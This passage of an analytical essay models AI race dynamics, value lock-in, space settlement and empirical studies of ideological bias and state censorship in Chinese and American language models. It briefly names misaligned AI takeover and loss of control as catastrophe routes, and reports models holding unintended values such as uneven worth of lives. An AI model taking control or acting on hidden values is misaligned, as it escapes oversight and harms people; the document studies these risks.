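Space may be the most important case. If settlers can defend a star system much more easily than outsiders can capture it, whoever owns each system at the start could keep it. MacAskill considers several ways of dividing them up. The most powerful groups at the time would own nearly everything under a "finders keepers" rule, as would the richest if governments held an auction. A more principled method might still be misguided, and its mistakes would last too. The settlement could happen soon after AI began to speed up research, since sending small spacecraft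 to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

Space could also make an economic lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson imagines a country that temporarily has 90% of world output because it is ahead in technology. On Earth, other countries would catch up once the leader ran out of things to invent. But if the leader claimed 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, the others could match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy. It is much less clear whether a country with 60% of output could claim nearly all of the solar system, because the others would see what was at stake and try to stop it.

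However, defence may not stay easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways around them. Nobody knows whether star systems will be easy to defend at the limits of technology. If many states settle space, an authoritarian leader may lock in its values only in its own territory. In the break-even model, that would lower d, the share of the future's value lost, rather than L.

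A ruler wouldn't need a permanent system at the start. MacAskill suggests that a government secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, until its position was permanent. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It only works if the risk of failure shrinks from one period to the next. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves each time, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10% in every period, the government has only about a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and is certain to fall eventually.

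MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the present variance in the value of the future. Variance is a measure of how spread out the possible values are. If V is the value of the future and X is everything that happens this century, it divides into two parts:

Var(V) = E[Var(V | X)] + Var(E[V | X])

The term E[Var(V | X)] on the right is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, for someone who knew how this century turned out. Var(E[V | X]) is the part that this century settles, and MacAskill estimates that it makes up about a third of the total. He attributes most of that third to things other than human extinction and AI takeover.

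His estimate could come from a one-in-three chance that everything is decided this century, with nothing decided otherwise, or from near-certainty that a few moderately important things are decided. It also covers events unrelated to which state leads, such as a change in how people treat digital minds. For both reasons, the estimate doesn't imply that L is a third.

### Competition and the wash-out objection

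Hutchinson and the persistence sceptics can point out that many historical effects that looked permanent at the time have since faded. MacAskill replies that history has been changeable because of things such as death, invention and conquest, and that technology may remove these causes of change. He thinks the American founders may already have had a permanent effect. Their liberal ideas have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years, and might last indefinitely if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds them into AI-run institutions.

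The reply shows that history is a poor guide if the causes of change disappear, but it is less convincing about whether they will. Several would have to disappear at once, and a state that had dealt with death and revolt could still lose a war. The founders' example also counts somewhat against the argument, since they could not have predicted most of what people later did in their name.

Competition may be the hardest cause of changing values to remove. Karnofsky has called lock-in a weak point in his own argument that this could be the most important century, and Assadi has argued that competition may shape future values. In 1998, Hanson described a future in which groups of space settlers varied widely and selection acted on their differences. If the groups that care most about expansion take over more territory, their values may spread regardless of what the first leader wanted. A small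 advantage in growth would be enough, because if two groups started at the same size and had room to keep expanding, after 10,000 years one that grew by 3% a year would be about 16,000 times as large as one that grew by 2.9%.

Finnveden and colleagues think AI might weaken this kind of selection. Today, some values spread because the people who hold them work harder, fight better or have more children. But if anyone can build equally capable AI for any purpose, a group that values art could expand as efficiently as one that values expansion, and enjoy its art later. The group would have to be willing to wait, because if it spends even a little of its income on art now, it will grow more slowly than a group that spends nothing on it. A dominant government could forbid the competition altogether, so the objection is strongest in a world with several powers. That is also the world that results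 if technology spreads easily.

Over a long enough time, some kind of lock-in is likely even if it is improbable in any one year. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the chance of lock-in would be about 63% within 1,000 years and 99% within 5,000. But this doesn't make L high, because the values that became permanent might belong to a government that had replaced the first leader centuries earlier.

### Estimating L

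L is therefore partly a question of whether a leading authoritarian state could lock in its values before it lost power or changed its mind. A simple formula, made up for this comparison, puts the main uncertainties together:

L = c / (1 + bT)

Here, c is the chance that the state would eventually gain and use the means to lock in its values, if it stayed in power long enough. T is the average number of years this would take, and b is the yearly chance that the state falls or abandons its values first. The formula assumes that the yearly chances of lock-in and failure stay constant. The table shows L when c is 1, for three values of b: about 2%, the failure rate of monarchies; 5%, which corresponds roughly to the median lifetime of 14 years; and about 13%, the failure rate of military regimes.

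| Average time to lock-in (T) | b = 2% | b = 5% | b = 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 20 years | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 50 years | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

These figures should then be multiplied by c, which is probably well below 1. The state could lock in its values only if it became dominant or held its territory securely, its AI systems stayed loyal, and its rulers wanted those values to be permanent. If c is 0.4, b is 5% and T is 20 years, L is 0.2. Someone who expects very fast progress and determined rulers might set c at 0.7, b at 3% and T at 5 years, which gives an L of about 0.6. Someone who expects technology to spread quickly and rulers to have other priorities might set c at 0.1, b at 5% and T at 50 years, which gives about 0.03. The 30% used in several earlier examples lies within this range, but there is no specific evidence for choosing it over other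 values in the range.

The historical data are most useful for estimating b. They suggest a lower b if the concern is authoritarian rule in general, because one autocracy so often replaces another. But disagreements about L will mostly come from c and T, on which there is little historical evidence. The hardest parts to judge are how easily rivals can copy the leader's AI and whether a ruler who could make a system permanent would choose to.

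Governments can also change L. Two rival states might agree that any treaty their machines enforce must expire after 30 years, or that neither will claim star systems until both have agreed how to divide them. In the opening example, where a liberal state has a 60% chance of leading, an agreement that cut L from 0.3 to 0.15 would halve the chance of authoritarian lock-in. To get the same reduction by racing, the liberal state would have to raise its chance of leading from 60% to 80%, twice the gain its advisers expected from skipping a year of safety tests.

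## Game-theoretic models of racing and catastrophe

The break-even formula assumes that one government can adjust the risk of catastrophe and the chance of a liberal lead alone. In a race, both also depend on the rival, which may shorten its testing if the government does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how far two states might push each other to cut testing.

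### How competition wears away safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ. It then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

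μ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 0.2, even the least able team can overtake the ablest by lowering its safety level by a little over 0.2. If μ is 2, a weak team can't catch a strong one however many precautions it drops.

Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

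Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They are all in the same position, so they all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The benefit of cutting safety is therefore ε × se/μ. The cost is that in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. Teams keep cutting until the benefit equals the cost:

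ε × se/μ = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With two teams, a μ of 0.2 and an e of 1, if both teams start at complete safety, either can give up one percentage point of safety to raise its chance of winning by five points, while raising its chance of causing a disaster by only half a point. Further cuts stop helping a team only when s has fallen to 0.1, because by then the winner will probably cause a disaster and winning is worth little. The probability of disaster is then 90%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.05, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe.

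With lower enmity, the probability of disaster falls to 33% at an e of 0.15 and to zero at 0.1 or below. Adding teams raises the risk: five teams with an e of 0.15 have a 73% chance of disaster. These figures aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how much speed a real laboratory gains by dropping a precaution, and the model doesn't let the teams agree to stop.

### An impartial observer's enmity

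The payoffs in Armstrong and his co-authors' paper fit the break-even model closely, though the paper doesn't discuss longtermism. In that model, a future led by a liberal state is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a future led by an authoritarian state is worth 1 − Ld on average. An impartial longtermist who wants the liberal state to win therefore has an e of roughly Ld. If lock-in has a 30% chance and would destroy half of the future's value, e is 0.15.

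If both sides judged the stakes this way, the chance of disaster in the example above would be 33%. If both treated a rival's victory as equal to extinction, it would be 90%. In this model, believing that losing the race would be as bad as extinction makes disaster more likely, though officials who talk this way may think they are only describing the stakes. That belief is consistent with thinking that L and d are both close to 1, but not with thinking that lock-in is uncertain or that life under the rival would still be worth a good deal.

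Real governments aren't impartial. Their leaders also care about national independence and their own power, which raises e, and a liberal government can change only its own attitude. The paper gives every team the same e, but we can also solve the model when the teams' e differs. If one team's e is 0.15 and the other's is still 1, the probability of disaster falls only from 90% to about 80%, and the less hostile team wins about 29% of the time. By that team's own measure, the expected value of the future still roughly doubles, from 0.09 to 0.18. Moderation by one team therefore helps, but far less than moderation by both.

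### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are less careful when they know more about one another. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams when μ is 1.

| What the teams know | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and so will a team that knows a rival is close behind. However, inspectors might reduce the danger without revealing who was ahead if they confirmed only that a laboratory had completed the safety tests it promised.

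When everyone's capability is public, the model also shows how a lead can buy safety. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team gives up the chase if these are equal:

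s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, capped at 1, without tempting the second team to overtake. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, and a lead of 0.4 allows 0.8. If the teams are more hostile and e is 1, the same lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of only 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

### Does fear of catastrophe stop a race?

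In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Later writers disagree about what happens if it is much worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions people often use to justify racing, that artificial superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that these assumptions imply a race would be extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy at home.

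They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to, and races only because it fears that the other will race. A treaty can therefore work in a trust dilemma without changing what either state wants, if each can reassure the other.

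David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states deciding when to deploy AGI. The AI is safe with probability π, and its value is then V. Otherwise it causes a ruin that costs each state D. Building it costs I, and the state that comes second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

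Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The loss from ruin, D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. Leading is therefore better than following whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

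Suppose that building the AI costs $1 trillion, it has an 80% chance of being safe, ruin would cost each state $100 trillion, and the second state gets nothing. Each state will rush to deploy once the AI is worth $1.25 trillion, although deployment has a positive expected value for the winner only if the AI is worth more than $26.25 trillion. If ruin would cost ten times as much, this break-even value rises to about $251 trillion, but states will still rush at $1.25 trillion. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds back can hope to avoid war, so a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive.

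Ruin cancels out of the comparison because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of failure, so holding back gives no protection. But in his own model, safety improves with time. The chance that AI is safe is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research, λ is the rate of progress, and e is the base of natural logarithms. If λ is 0.2 per year, AI deployed after five years of research has a 37% chance of causing ruin, which falls to 14% after ten years. Two states that could make each other wait would have a strong reason to do so, and the worse the ruin, the stronger the reason. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the states choose before the race begins and cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

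Tan's solutions change what the winner stands to gain or lose. A regulator could make each developer post a deposit and forfeit it for deploying an uncertified system, but the ideal deposit would be twice the cost of global ruin, which nobody could pay. Sharing the prize is more practical. In the example above, both states would wait as long as was best for them jointly if the loser was sure to get about 49% of the value. Such a promise would lower enmity in the earlier sense, since a state that lost the race without a catastrophe would give up little. However, the promise would have to cover power and security as well as money, and a winner able to dominate everyone might break it.

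### Four strategic worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) take a position between these two. In their model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing one. The 15% is an assumption, based partly on surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction at about 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance of very bad outcomes at 10% or more. The model has four possible results, which they call worlds, depending on the size of the capability gap, the value of winning, the severity of a catastrophe, and how unpredictable the race is.

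| World | What the leading state does | What the trailing state does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the other to | Pauses if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

In this model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. C can be larger than 1, so catastrophe can be far worse than defeat. On the earlier scale, enmity is W/(1 + C), the drop in payoff from a safe win to a safe loss divided by the drop from a safe win to catastrophe. We can use this ratio to compare the paper with the longtermist calculation.

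Suppose that the two states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and the better-placed state nearly always wins. Roussel and colleagues represent the last condition by setting their uncertainty parameter, σ, to 0.1. Their formulas then imply that a pause by both states is stable if C is at least about 1.6, and that a state should pause even if its rival races if C is at least about 8.9. These conditions are equivalent to an enmity, e, of at most about 0.39 and 0.10 respectively. A longtermist with an L of 0.3 and a d of 0.5 has an e of 0.15, which is between the two limits, in the Trust world. This person should want their country to pause if the rival will pause, and to race if it won't. If d were only 0.05, e would be 0.015, and pausing would be best whatever the rival did.

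In the middle case, racing is only slightly better than pausing alone. If both states race, the expected value of the future is about 0.786. If one pauses alone, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but it causes no catastrophe if it wins, and the expected value is about 0.773. Making the race less predictable reverses this ranking. With a σ of 0.2, a longtermist should pause alone at any e below about 0.32, because cutting corners gives the racer a less reliable advantage.

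A lead has a similar effect. If one state is ahead by just enough to cancel the speed its rival gains from racing, it should pause alone at any e below about 0.28, compared with 0.10 when they are level (again with a σ of 0.1). But the trailing state will join the pause only if its own e is below about 0.24, compared with 0.39 when they are level, because it is likely to lose unless it cuts corners. If both states' enmities are between about 0.24 and 0.28, they are in the Subversion world, where only the leader is careful.

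The disagreement with Tan seems to come from his assumption that a state's restraint changes neither the rival's behaviour nor the chance of ruin, so the fear of ruin can't affect the state's decision. In the four-world model, a careful state might win, and its win is safe, so enough fear makes it pause even if its rival races. Katzke and Futerman also expect restraint to change the rival's behaviour. Roussel and colleagues argue that expert warnings, opinion polls and new safety institutes since 2023 show governments taking catastrophe more seriously. That evidence is rather weak, since a government can set up a safety institute and still think that losing would be worse. They also assume that a mutual pause removes all risk, which a real pause might not do.

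### Whether an agreement would last

A state that has signed an agreement might still break it in secret. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine this temptation for a treaty enforced by AI chips that carry a tamper-resistant processor, which could prove to other countries how their owner had used them. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of both losing the race and catastrophe at 0. The agreement is stable if:

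U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the chance that an open race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state should cheat only if cheating gives it at least a 74% chance of winning. If inspectors discovered cheating quickly, the cheater's chance of winning would stay much closer to 50%.

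Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat and catastrophe as equally bad is probably unrealistic, because states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. That preference makes cheating more tempting, since a state that cheats and loses still has something left. The 74% falls to about 61% if defeat is worth 0.5, and to about 51% if it is worth 0.7.

These figures hold the prize for winning at 1.5, which is why they seem to contradict the earlier finding that lower enmity makes a race safer. At low e, they describe a state that can tolerate defeat but badly wants to dominate, and that combination is dangerous. For an impartial longtermist, a low e shrinks the prize as well. If e is 0.15 and an agreement leads to a future halfway in value between the two victories, winning is worth only about 1.08 times as much as cooperating. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, such a person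 wouldn't cheat even if certain to win.

### The case for competing

None of these models shows that a liberal state should stop trying to lead in AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race. Someone who supports competing can accept that extinction would be worse than defeat and still argue that a strong lead is the best protection against both.

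The formula s = Δ/e supports this argument. A state a few weeks ahead can't stop to investigate a worrying test result, but a state two years ahead can. The United States is also more likely than China to gain such a lead, because it is ahead now. If China overtook it, the Chinese lead would probably be narrow at first, and both countries would be under pressure to hurry. A large American lead might also discourage war, because China would see little chance of winning. However, a country that saw itself falling hopelessly behind might be more willing to gamble.

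A rival may also be less careful. Most research on misaligned AI has come from Western countries, and fewer people in China seem to have thought about the problem in depth. But a Chinese project under state control might face less competition from other domestic companies. In Tan's model, a state that thinks its rival is less careful has an extra motive to deploy first. He calls this the "saviour premium" and sets it at D(π₁ − π₂), where π₁ is the probability the state assigns to its own AI being safe and π₂ is the probability it assigns to its rival's AI being safe.

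The premium can be very large. In the earlier example, where ruin costs $100 trillion, a state that thought its AI was one percentage point safer than its rival's would have a reason to deploy first even if the AI was economically worthless. That reason is good if the state is right, but two states can each believe they are the careful one. Both will then hurry, and the people most afraid of catastrophe may hurry the most, even though at least one of the states is mistaken.

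Supporters of competing also doubt that the rival would stop if their own country did. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this objection after prominent scientists called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment. If Chinese companies went ahead during an American pause, the United States would lose its lead and most of the danger would remain.

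### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a state as racing if speed is the main aim of its AI policy, so that it avoids any rule that might slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. By this definition, a state can try to stay ahead without racing. They argue that racing is against a state's own interests, even if it wins.

AI could cause several different catastrophes, and technical work on alignment would prevent only one of them, misaligned takeover. Someone could also misuse an obedient AI, a rival could start a war to stop the winner, many smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand over control to AI because competition rewarded it. If these five risks were independent and each were 3%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14%. If racing doubled each risk, it would be about 27%. But Dung and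 Hellrigel-Holderbaum count as a catastrophe any event about as bad as the deaths of 100 million people. Many such events would not be existential catastrophes, so a longtermist can't count that whole probability toward p.

Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that shows a model is dangerous helps only if somebody can then delay the model. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Aschenbrenner's side can reply that better AI will speed up safety research too, which may be true of technical work, but it won't do much to speed up legislation or negotiations between governments.

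The prize for winning may also be smaller than it looks. Perhaps no single improvement in AI would let a country dominate the others, so the leader would have to be many steps ahead. Such a lead is hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judge that AI companies have reached only the second or third of five levels of security, and that well-resourced states could steal their models. A rival that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb data centres. If AI improved itself quickly enough to create a decisive lead, the leader might lose control of it and so never benefit.

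They present the argument as a series of payoff tables for two states. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Outcome for a state | As supporters of racing see it | After the objections | With useful cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs in the left-hand column form a prisoner's dilemma, and those in the right-hand column form a trust dilemma. The objections to racing aren't enough to turn the first into the second, because in the middle column racing still never does worse than holding back, and does better if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on the claim that cooperation has large benefits of its own, such as shared safety research and less risk of war. If we read the right-hand payoffs as exact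 amounts, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of doing the same.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they don't think any rival is. A country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same, so believing that a race is inevitable may help cause one. In 2025 they argued that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little and laboratories in both countries were still publishing many of their models. That description is becoming dated, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still find that China doesn't appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Alibaba's plan is evidence that it is, though the Chinese government may not share the company's ambitions.

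Rendall and colleagues also explain why a race could lead to war. Governments can count missiles, but they can't reliably measure how powerful a rival's AI is, so two countries might both expect to win. A country might also attack early if it thought its rival's AI was about to start improving itself rapidly. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this prediction, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction won't fight over it, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

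One alternative to racing is deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any project that comes too close to superintelligence. This could buy time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether it is wise. If projects became too secure for cyberattacks, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. They are more confident about agreements that inspectors can check and penalties for breaking them, though they concede that few people have worked out effective penalties.

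### When each side is right

The opening example can show where the two sides disagree. Suppose the authoritarian state can also skip a year of safety tests. Each state that does so adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe and raises its own chance of leading by ten points at the other's expense. These numbers are invented, like the originals. The table gives the expected value of the future when L is 0.3.

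| Who skips the tests | d = 0.5 | d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 0.846 | 0.895 |
| Only the liberal state | 0.850 | 0.886 |
| Only the authoritarian state | 0.823 | 0.883 |
| Both states | 0.827 | 0.875 |

If authoritarian lock-in would destroy half of the future's value, the liberal state does slightly better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does. So supporters of competing are right if the rival's decision is already fixed. But if the rival would respond by skipping its own tests, the liberal state ends up with the same 60% chance of leading as before and a 12% chance of catastrophe, and loses far more than it had hoped to gain. Skipping the tests is a mistake if the chance of that response is about 17% or higher. If lock-in would destroy only 5% of the future's value, the liberal state should keep its tests even if the authoritarian state has already dropped its own.

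The case for competing is stronger when a state can extend its lead without taking more risks, and when it will use the lead to be careful. A national lead may not be enough to let companies be careful, because American companies compete with one another as well as with China. A company can't safely use a two-year lead over China to slow down if another American company is two months behind. Better protection against the theft of AI models would help a liberal state to lead without making its AI more dangerous. If half of the future's value is at stake, raising the chance of a liberal lead by five percentage points without adding risk would bring the expected value to 0.853. Skipping the tests would bring it to 0.850, even if the rival never responded.

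## Evidence from present AI systems and their developers

The break-even formula and the models of racing both assume that if a state wins, its values will shape the future. For that to happen, the AI its companies build has to acquire the state's values, and the companies have to be able to control it. Today's systems are far weaker than the AI in those models, but researchers can test whether either condition holds for them.

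### How models from different countries describe politics

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how positive or negative its writer seemed about the person. They used this method rather than asking for opinions directly because a small change in a question's wording can change the answer.

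The figures whom American models rated much more favourably in English than Chinese models did in Chinese were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those whom the Chinese models favoured were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes both the country and the language, and language matters a great deal by itself. The largest pattern in the results, which accounted for 55% of the variation, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in Western languages tended towards the progressive end, and answers in the other languages towards the nationalist end.

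Companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to politicians who stood for equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those who stood for national sovereignty and central authority. In China, Baidu's model leaned more towards central planning than Alibaba's, which seems to be aimed at customers both abroad and at home. So even if a state's values affect its AI, future values might depend on which of its companies won. Buyl and colleagues did not look for the causes of these differences, because most developers reveal too little about how they build their models.

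### What governments require

One possible cause is Chinese law. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and they ban content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer a generative AI service to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

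The US government has also tried to influence the politics of AI, but with a much narrower rule. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models. It gives "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of an ideology that developers shouldn't build in. Companies can still sell any model to other customers, though they may not want to maintain a separate version for the government. Buyl and colleagues had already warned that nobody can define ideological neutrality clearly, so politicians can easily abuse rules that require it.

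The Chinese rules seem to have a large effect. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations with each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were badly wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

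The gap probably doesn't arise mainly because the Chinese models learned from text that had already been censored. If it did, asking in English should have removed most of the gap, but that made much less difference than the model's country of origin. The gap was also much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, so poor technology can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was a version from before the rules took effect in August 2023. That fits with the rules having changed what companies did, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu say their data can't prove the cause.

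Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the word for the government. One version might be about Beijing and Shanghai, another about Washington and Atlanta, and a third about invented towns. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the organising supported the government. Earlier research had found the same pattern in the censorship of Chinese social media, where officials often tolerate complaints but not collective action.

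Liu and colleagues' comparison of Chinese and American models as groups was less conclusive. The gap in refusals between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But each group had only four models, and 17 of the 70 possible ways of dividing the eight into two groups of four would give a gap at least as large. Leaving out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, makes the gap disappear. The test with the changed place names is much better evidence because it compares each model with itself.

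Censorship can also make a model look cautious. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether 19 models would help with information operations, models from two Chinese laboratories seemed relatively safe because they often refused. Researchers then tried 50 well-founded claims that the Chinese government dislikes, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. They concluded that censorship explained part of this apparent safety. A government that judged whether Chinese developers were more careful than American ones only by counting refusals could therefore mistake censorship for caution.

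A leading state might also export its restrictions. If a company builds them into a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone who copies the model copies the restrictions too. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the censorship was in the weights and how much in filters the companies run separately, but they found the extra caution about China even in models whose weights anyone can download.

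### American morals in Chinese models

Outside politics, a model's country of origin seems to matter much less. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires about morality to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. One asks how far respondents agree with statements about values such as care, equality and loyalty. The other asks whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty are justifiable.

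All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the questions about what is justifiable, the models' answers were closer to Americans' by 0.30 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. This gap differed by only 0.03 between Chinese and American models. On the other questionnaire, the researchers found no sign that either group of models was closer to its own country's people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, made only a small difference.

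This doesn't contradict the evidence of censorship, because the researchers left out questions about political systems, for which they had no Chinese answers to compare. A model can answer questions about divorce as most Americans would and still refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square. An exploratory test in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) suggests roughly this pattern. DeepSeek's moral judgements differed most from those of four American models when the questions were in Mandarin and concerned institutional situations such as corruption.

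A state's influence can also cross borders without the state imposing any rule or winning the AI race. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese text that developers can use for training. They found that 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times as many documents as came from the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions.

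To see how such text affects a model, they used it to further train a small American model, Meta's Llama 2. After training on only 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese government, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model said that it was. After training on 64,000 articles, the model said that China was a democracy.

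Commercial American models show signs of the same influence. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers about China without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions about other subjects. Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less press freedom a country had, the more its language's answers tended to favour its rulers, relative to answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

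The comparison between countries can't prove that state media caused the difference, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what they train on. But the experiment with Llama shows the explanation is plausible, so a liberal state could lead in AI and still build some of an authoritarian state's propaganda into its models. Developers could probably reduce the problem by choosing training data more carefully, if they knew to look for it.

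### Values that nobody chose

Some of a model's apparent values may come from neither its government nor its developer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. For lives in a given country, they fitted this formula:

U(N) = a ln N + b

U is the value the model places on N lives, and a and b are constants fitted to its choices for that country. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that American lives were worth less than Chinese lives, which were worth less than Pakistani lives. An American company built the model, and no developer is known to have intended these valuations.

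The ten-to-one ratio may reflect only a slight preference between countries. If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is e^(Δb/a), where e is the base of natural logarithms and Δb is the difference between the two values of b. When a model's preferences depend little on the number of lives, a is small, so even a small Δb produces a large ratio. If Δb is 0.23, the ratio is about 1.3 when a is 1 and about ten when a is 0.1.

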